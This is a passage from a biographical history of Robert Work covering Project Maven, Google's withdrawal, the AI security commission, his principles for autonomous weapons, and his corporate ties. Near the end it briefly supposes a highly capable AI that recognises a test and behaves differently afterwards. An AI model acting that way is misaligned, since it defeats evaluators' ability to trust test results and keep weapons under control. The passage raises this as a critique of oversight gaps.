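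Work wanted a project that would show what AI could do for the military. Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence colonel at the Pentagon, proposed computer vision, which is software that recognises objects in images. This was a sensible place to start because commercial programs could already do it. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on Maven, Work asked for a demonstration, and one of Cukor's colleagues went to San Francisco and paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage. The model, which put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared, was crude but impressed Work.

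Work set up the project on 26 April 2017 in a Department of Defense memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*. He wrote that the Pentagon had taken only "tentative steps" with AI and had to move much faster. The team began with six people, and he wanted working software in the field by the end of the year. Cukor told the Department of Defense that the software would first look for 38 classes of objects, mainly to help in the fight against Islamic State.

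Manson, in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, found that Cukor and his backers had wanted to use AI for targeting from the outset. This would fit Work's theory, since a battle network finds things quickly so that forces can strike them. The first version of Project Maven could not launch weapons, as Breaking Defense's *DSD Work Unleashes AI on Intel Data* (2017) assured readers.

Five months after Work left, the team met the deadline by deploying its algorithms in Somalia. The special operations troops there found the software useless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped them get some use out of it. During one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed, but more than half of its detections were wrong.

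An early article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists was much more positive, calling Maven's success "frankly incredible" and reporting strong praise from its users. Manson's account is more convincing on this point because it draws on hundreds of interviews and details what went wrong. The error rate alone does not make the software worthless, since analysts can dismiss false alarms and may value a detection that everyone else missed. But checking false alarms takes up time that Maven was supposed to save.

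Cukor argued that the only way to improve such software was to use it in real operations before it was ready. The algorithms did improve, which supports his argument, but this is a risky way to develop a system meant for targeting, because an undetected error can kill someone.

### Resistance and verdicts

The armed services were the strongest opponents of the Third Offset inside the Pentagon. They feared that spending on new technology would leave them with fewer brigades, squadrons and ships, and some officials planned to wait until Work left. Jim McCarthy, a retired naval officer who had worked on the effort, told Gentile and colleagues that the Navy agreed with its basic premises but still had to pay for its existing fleet, and could not modernise much more without giving up some missions. This is a fair defence, and the sums were small anyway. The $25 billion that Work said had gone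 into new projects between 2016 and 2018 was about 1.4 percent of the Pentagon's spending.

Hasik, a professor at the National Defense University, objected to the plan itself. Work kept insisting that the Third Offset was about new ways of fighting and organising as well as technology, but in a major speech in Brussels in April 2016 he talked almost entirely about autonomy and AI. Hasik argued that the plan lacked a theory of victory, an explanation of how these tools would defeat an opponent or make it give up. He also doubted that the United States would keep a lead in AI, since China could use the same commercial technology, and argued that intelligent weapons might do the most harm to the side that depends on large ports, airbases and carriers.

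Hasik suggested blockading China's sea trade from a distance instead, which would need no technological leap. But a blockade works slowly and might not stop China from seizing territory quickly, so his alternative is weaker than his criticism. Work told Manea in 2018 that the Third Offset had not yet produced any concept for NATO comparable to the 1980s plans for striking Soviet forces behind the front. The Congressional Research Service's *What Next for the Third Offset Strategy?* (2017) reports complaints from other analysts that the effort had no clear priorities and offered one remedy for every defence problem.

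Gentile and colleagues thought it too early to say whether the Third Offset had offset Chinese and Russian capabilities. They concluded that it had succeeded in shaping the 2018 National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon's main statement of priorities, and in bringing the department closer to Silicon Valley. The Pentagon's Joint History and Research Office commissioned their study, which relies heavily on interviews with participants. Gentile and colleagues acknowledge that participants' memories are subjective, but their most favourable evidence comes from people who were judging their own work.

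The 2018 strategy resembles what Work had been saying. It put competition with China and Russia ahead of terrorism and stressed AI, autonomy and commercial technology. Gentile and colleagues admit they cannot prove a direct link, and Russia's seizure of Crimea and China's military build-up were leading other officials to similar views. The case for success in Silicon Valley is weaker. DIUx became permanent in 2018, but Carter had started it, and the same history describes Google's withdrawal from Maven as a blow.

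After Work left office, Patrick Shanahan chaired the panel only once, and it met for the last time in the summer of 2018. Gentile and colleagues argue that the panel was no longer needed because the Pentagon had accepted its ideas. But General Paul Selva, who had chaired it with Work, worried that the ideas existed mainly in a strategy document, which the next secretary could replace.

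## The AI commission and later work, 2017–2026

After leaving the Pentagon in July 2017, Work returned to CNAS as a fellow and joined several company boards. Within a year he publicly defended Project Maven, the drone-video programme he had approved, against protests by employees of Google, one of its contractors.

### Google and Project Maven

Google started on Maven in late 2017. Its role stayed secret for months, according to The Intercept (2019), which broke the story along with Gizmodo. In April 2018 about 3,100 employees signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the work and promise never to build "warfare technology". According to CBS News' *Google Employees Demand Company Stop Work On U.S. Military Project*, they wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war" and that the project would irreparably damage its brand. Google had insisted that its technology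 was for "non-offensive uses only".

More than a dozen employees resigned. Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against autonomous weapons, supported the protesters. He asked whether Google, which holds personal data on billions of people in many countries, should be strengthening the military dominance of one of those countries.

In May Google decided not to renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. On 7 June it published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violates international norms.

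At a conference in Washington on 26 June, Work responded that Google's employees had created "an enormous moral hazard" for themselves. He seems to have meant that refusing to help can also lead to deaths, rather than the term's usual meaning in economics, which is taking more risks because someone else would bear the losses. He granted that Maven might lead to US forces "taking a shot", but said it might also save 500 Americans, allies or innocent civilians. According to Defense One's *Google's Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018), he said the Pentagon had picked video analysis because it was supposed to be the least objectionable use of AI.

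At the same event Heather Roff, a researcher at Cambridge University, replied that counting "lives saved" hides a technology's less direct effects. Her objection is good because better surveillance can lead commanders to order more strikes. Work's figure of 500 was only an illustration, and nobody could have known in 2018 whether Maven would save lives overall.

Work also accused Google of inconsistency for opening an AI centre in Beijing. Under China's policy of "civil-military fusion", companies and universities are expected to share technology with the armed forces. In Breaking Defense's *Google Helps Chinese Military, Why Not US?* (2018), Work said that the Chinese military would use "anything that's going on in that center". Google denied working with the Chinese military. Elsa Kania, a China specialist at Work's think tank, saw no definitive public evidence that Google's activities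 in China had directly helped the Chinese military, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military*. Work's worry was reasonable, but he stated it as a certainty. Even if he was right, that was at least as good a reason for Google to close the Beijing centre as to work on Maven.

Google's departure set Maven back but did not stop it. Kraus recounts that the military used Google's algorithms in Afghanistan until the contract ended, then hired another company to maintain them. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended its work on Maven. By then Palantir, a data-analysis firm, was building what became the Maven Smart System, which combines AI detections with maps and other intelligence. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a US Army corps used the system to send the Ukrainians the locations of possible targets, 267 of them on the busiest day.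 NATO bought its own version in 2025.

Maven played a much larger part in the US campaign against Iran in 2026. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model through the Maven Smart System to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. US forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

The employees were therefore right about the project's direction, and Google's assurance about non-offensive uses proved wrong. Whether Google was wrong to help is a separate question, and many people who accept AI targeting against Russian forces would object to it elsewhere. Google has moved closer to Work's position. Fortune (2026) reports that the company removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, and that employees were protesting its Pentagon work again in 2026.

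### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) through section 1051 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. It was to advise Congress and the president on what the United States needed to do about AI for its security. Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 members, who started work in the spring of 2019. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Work was vice chair, though the press often called him co-chair. Ylli Bajraktari, who had helped Work plan the Third Offset, was executive director.

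The members approved the 756-page final report on 1 March 2021, and the commission closed that October. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They described China as a peer in many areas of AI and ahead in some applications, and took seriously its ambition to lead the world within a decade. Much of the military argument came directly from the Third Offset. NSCAI's *Final Report* argued that people could not keep up with drone swarms, missiles or cyber attacks at machine speed without AI of their own.

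Congress had already included 19 recommendations from the commission's interim reports in the defence act for 2021, according to The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*. They included testing recruits for computational thinking and funding civilian AI research. By December 2024 Congress and the executive branch had carried out about a fifth of all the commission's recommendations, which is not bad for an advisory body, but several of the biggest failed.

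The commission wanted to double federal spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. On that schedule the government would have spent $16 billion in fiscal year 2025, but CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* puts actual spending at about $3.3 billion. Private investment in American AI passed $109 billion in 2024, so there was no general shortage of money. But Schmidt and Work had wanted public funds partly because they feared that only a few big companies and powerful states would be able to afford the largest breakthroughs, a problem that private investment does little to solve.

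The commission had more success with its recommendations on computer chips. The United States no longer made the most advanced ones, and most of the world's supply came from Taiwan, 110 miles from China. The commission proposed spending about $35 billion to rebuild American production and using export controls to keep China at least two generations behind. In 2022 Congress passed $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies, and the government restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. The Netherlands and Japan, which make some of the most important machines, followed with their own restrictions in 2023. The commission was not solely responsible for these results, since President Biden had backed a $37 billion plan in Congress the week before the report came out.

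The commission called the shortage of skilled people the greatest obstacle to military use of AI. It proposed a digital service academy, a civilian reserve corps of technologists and easier immigration for experts. It also wanted a Technology Competitiveness Council under the vice president, modelled on the National Security Council. Neither the academy nor the council existed when Biden left office in January 2025.

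By that year the armed forces and the intelligence agencies were supposed to be "AI-ready", with shared data systems, trained staff and new ways of fighting. Work was already pessimistic about this in September 2021. *Bob Work, Former Deputy Secretary of Defense, Comments on JAIC's AI Race* (Sybert, 2021) reports him saying that the Pentagon was at risk of losing the race and should copy Naval Reactors, the powerful central office that runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion. Jack Shanahan, the general who had led Maven, thought the comparison only partly apt because AI was more like electricity. Shanahan's point is convincing, because one office can control a few kinds of reactor, but software for supply, intelligence and missile defence has far less in common.

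Five years later, parts of the Pentagon were using AI heavily, but the rest of the department had not been prepared for it. Kane and Chaudhry warn that adoption will stay confined to a handful of offices unless the Pentagon builds up its workforce, policies and testing. The Pentagon missed its own July 2026 deadline for demonstrating a set of priority AI projects.

Testing is the most worrying gap. The commission wanted the government to have "justified confidence" in its AI systems and to improve the Pentagon's ability to test them. But in January 2026 the Pentagon told its offices to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of release, and a new board gained the power to waive testing rules that are not set by law. Weaker procedures would undermine the commission's argument for autonomous weapons, which relied partly on trust in the Pentagon's testing and review procedures.

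The commission asked the United States to declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for such decisions. In November 2024 Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

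### The case for autonomous weapons

The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. When it discussed its draft report in January 2021, Work said such weapons should make fewer mistakes than people do in battle, and so cause fewer casualties. "It is a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis," he said, as quoted in *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons* (Dastin and Dave, 2021).

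He made the full argument that April in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for CNAS. Several of its sentences match the commission's chapter on autonomous weapons almost word for word, which suggests that Work contributed heavily to the chapter.

The paper distinguishes two kinds of weapon by what a person decides before switching them on. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person chooses a target or a specific group of targets, and the weapon guides itself to them. American forces have used these since 1943, when the Navy began using the Fido torpedo, which homed in on the sound of German submarines. With an autonomous weapon, a person chooses only where and when to activate it, and the weapon picks the target. One example is CAPTOR, a deep-water mine from 1979 that listened for enemy submarines and then released a torpedo.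 It carried little risk to civilians because it ignored surface ships.

Work's main evidence concerned human error. According to one analysis of the war in Afghanistan, mistaken identity caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted, and people made most of those mistakes. He also cited the USS Vincennes, a cruiser whose overloaded crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. He thought better software for combining sensor data might have prevented the shootdown.

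These cases show that people make terrible mistakes, but not that autonomous weapons would make fewer, which Work was right to call a hypothesis. Software that helps a crew identify an aircraft can prevent an accident like the Vincennes shootdown while leaving the decision to fire with the crew. Work also wrote that weapons with autonomous functions had been safe and reliable for eight decades, citing the Patriot air defence system as an example. But during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American jet after mistaking them for missiles, killing three airmen.

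Work proposed seven principles for using these weapons:

1. A responsible human chain of command must direct every use and set its limits.
2. Only people may decide to start a sequence of actions that could kill someone, including switching on an autonomous weapon.
3. Human responsibility can never pass to a machine.
4. Whoever authorises or operates the weapon must know enough about its abilities, the target and the surroundings, including any civilians, to judge whether the attack is lawful.
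5. Once a person has started the attack, the weapon may finish it without further oversight, within set limits of time, place and law.
6. Supervision during the attack is optional and depends on the circumstances.
7. Commanders must act on any sign that a weapon is not behaving as expected, and must investigate unintended attacks on civilians.

The fourth principle partly answers the question, left open in *20YY*, of how much a human controller needs to know. Most of the disagreement is over the fifth and sixth. Work gave the example of a bomb that releases 40 small munitions, each finding its own armoured vehicle within seconds. Supervising all of them would take 40 operators, and he argued that requiring this might push commanders back to unguided bombs that kill more bystanders.

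The example is convincing because the munitions fly for only seconds, over a group of vehicles that a person has already chosen. It applies much less to a weapon that searches a wide area for a long time. The Pentagon developed one such weapon, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, which could search 62 square miles for missile launchers, but never fielded it because leaders feared it would hit the wrong things. Work took this as proof that the Pentagon is careful. It is also a reason to require supervision of such weapons, which his principles do not require.

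In 2017, Work said that the United States would probably never build a completely autonomous robot that uses lethal force, but by 2021 he was defending the Pentagon's freedom to develop fully autonomous weapons. He could still say that humans always decide to use force, but that decision might now consist of switching the weapon on.

### The reply from campaigners

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition for a treaty, argues that only people can judge whether an attack is proportionate, and that human control is needed to assign blame for war crimes. Thirty countries wanted a ban at the time. Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, said that the commission's focus on competing with Chinese and Russian investment "only serves to encourage arms races". The BBC's *Biden urged to back AI weapons to counter China and Russia threats* quotes the roboticist Noel Sharkey, a campaign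 spokesman, predicting that the report would lead to "grave violations of international law".

The International Committee of the Red Cross took a position between the two. According to Just Security, it wanted strict limits on which types of autonomous weapon armies use and where, and wanted people to be able to supervise the weapons, step in and switch them off. Work would have left that last requirement to commanders.

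NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* gives three main reasons against a treaty banning autonomous weapons. States had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is. Nobody could check compliance without reading the code inside other countries' weapons. Russia and China would probably break their promises, so a ban would mostly restrain countries that obey the law.

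The difficulty of verification is a serious problem for any ban, but the commission did not insist on verification for nuclear weapons. It admitted that nobody could verify a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, yet still thought the promise worthwhile because it would make each side less afraid of the other. Some limits on autonomous weapons, such as a ban on ones that hunt people in cities, could have the same effect. The commission probably treated the two cases differently because the nuclear promise required no change in American policy, whereas the Pentagon wanted to keep its options open on other weapons.

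### China, accidents and loss of control

Work saw competition with China as a contest over values as well as power. In SparkCognition Government Systems' *5 Questions on AI-Readiness for SGS Board Member Robert Work* (2022), he said that the two countries were close to parity in AI and that China would sell surveillance technology to other governments, making them more authoritarian. He thought the United States would probably be unable to keep pace if it had not laid the foundations of its response by 2025. He wanted American systems to protect privacy and civil liberties from the start, because citizens would otherwise turn against them.

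Work and Schmidt told the country to "embrace the AI competition". In its chapter on autonomous weapons, the commission warned that competition could push states to field untested systems and to favour designs that react too quickly for people to oversee. It also warned that such systems could start or escalate a conflict by accident, and recommended talks with Russia and China about the risk. These proposals are sensible, but talks are slow, and in the rest of the report the commission urged the government to hurry. The Pentagon's 30-day rule of 2026 creates the kind of pressure the commission warned about, though the commission had also called for faster adoption.

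In his 2021 paper, Work wrote that AI was brittle in unexpected circumstances and that commanders should not expect too much from it. To reduce the chance of "loss of control", by which he meant a weapon that stops behaving as its operators expect, he proposed testing, training, and limits on where and how long a weapon may operate. These measures suit a weapon with a narrow task, but they would be much less adequate for a highly capable AI system that could recognise a test and behave differently afterwards, a problem the paper does not discuss.

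### Company posts and conflicts of interest

Work has held many posts since 2017, often at companies that sell to the Pentagon.

| Organisation | Post | Start | Latest known listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Distinguished senior fellow, senior counsellor for defence | After July 2017 | September 2025 |
| Raytheon (now RTX), a weapons maker | Director | 2017 | September 2025 |
| Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory | Senior fellow | October 2017 | September 2025 |
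| Govini, a data company | Adviser, then chairman | 2018; chairman from June 2020 | July 2025 |
| SparkCognition Government Systems, an AI company | Chairman, later described as board member | June 2020 | February 2022 |
| WestExec, a consulting firm | Principal | By 2021 | Undated |
| Special Competitive Studies Project, Schmidt's successor to the commission | Board of advisers | After October 2021 | October 2023 |

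The best evidence of Work's current posts is for those at CNAS and Govini, but it dates from 2025. Such profiles also go out of date. CNAS still described him as a Govini adviser two months after Govini's *Hon. Robert O. Work* gave his title as chairman. At CNAS he also worked on a defence technology task force with two other former Pentagon officials, Ellen Lord and Michael Brown.

Criticism over conflicts of interest was mostly about the commission as a whole. Its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, and the BBC pointed out that many members' employers had bid for government AI contracts, including a $10 billion Pentagon deal. The members served in a personal capacity, and two, Andrew Moore of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, abstained on two chapters because of perceived conflicts, as VentureBeat reported.

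NSCAI's *Preface* also stresses the commission's openness, citing five public meetings and more than 2,500 pages of released material, but it omits that some of this openness resulted from a lawsuit. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued in 2019 after the commission refused to release records. A federal court ruled that the commission had to answer requests for documents, and in June 2020 it ruled that the commission also had to hold open meetings.

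When Work published his principles for autonomous weapons in April 2021, he was a director of Raytheon, which makes the Patriot system he cited, and he chaired Govini. The paper's author note mentions only his consulting firm, TeamWork. These posts probably did not create his views, because he had argued for unmanned combat aircraft since 2007, long before he joined the boards. But the paper recommends keeping the Pentagon free to buy autonomous weapons, and it should have disclosed that its author was a director of a company that could sell them.
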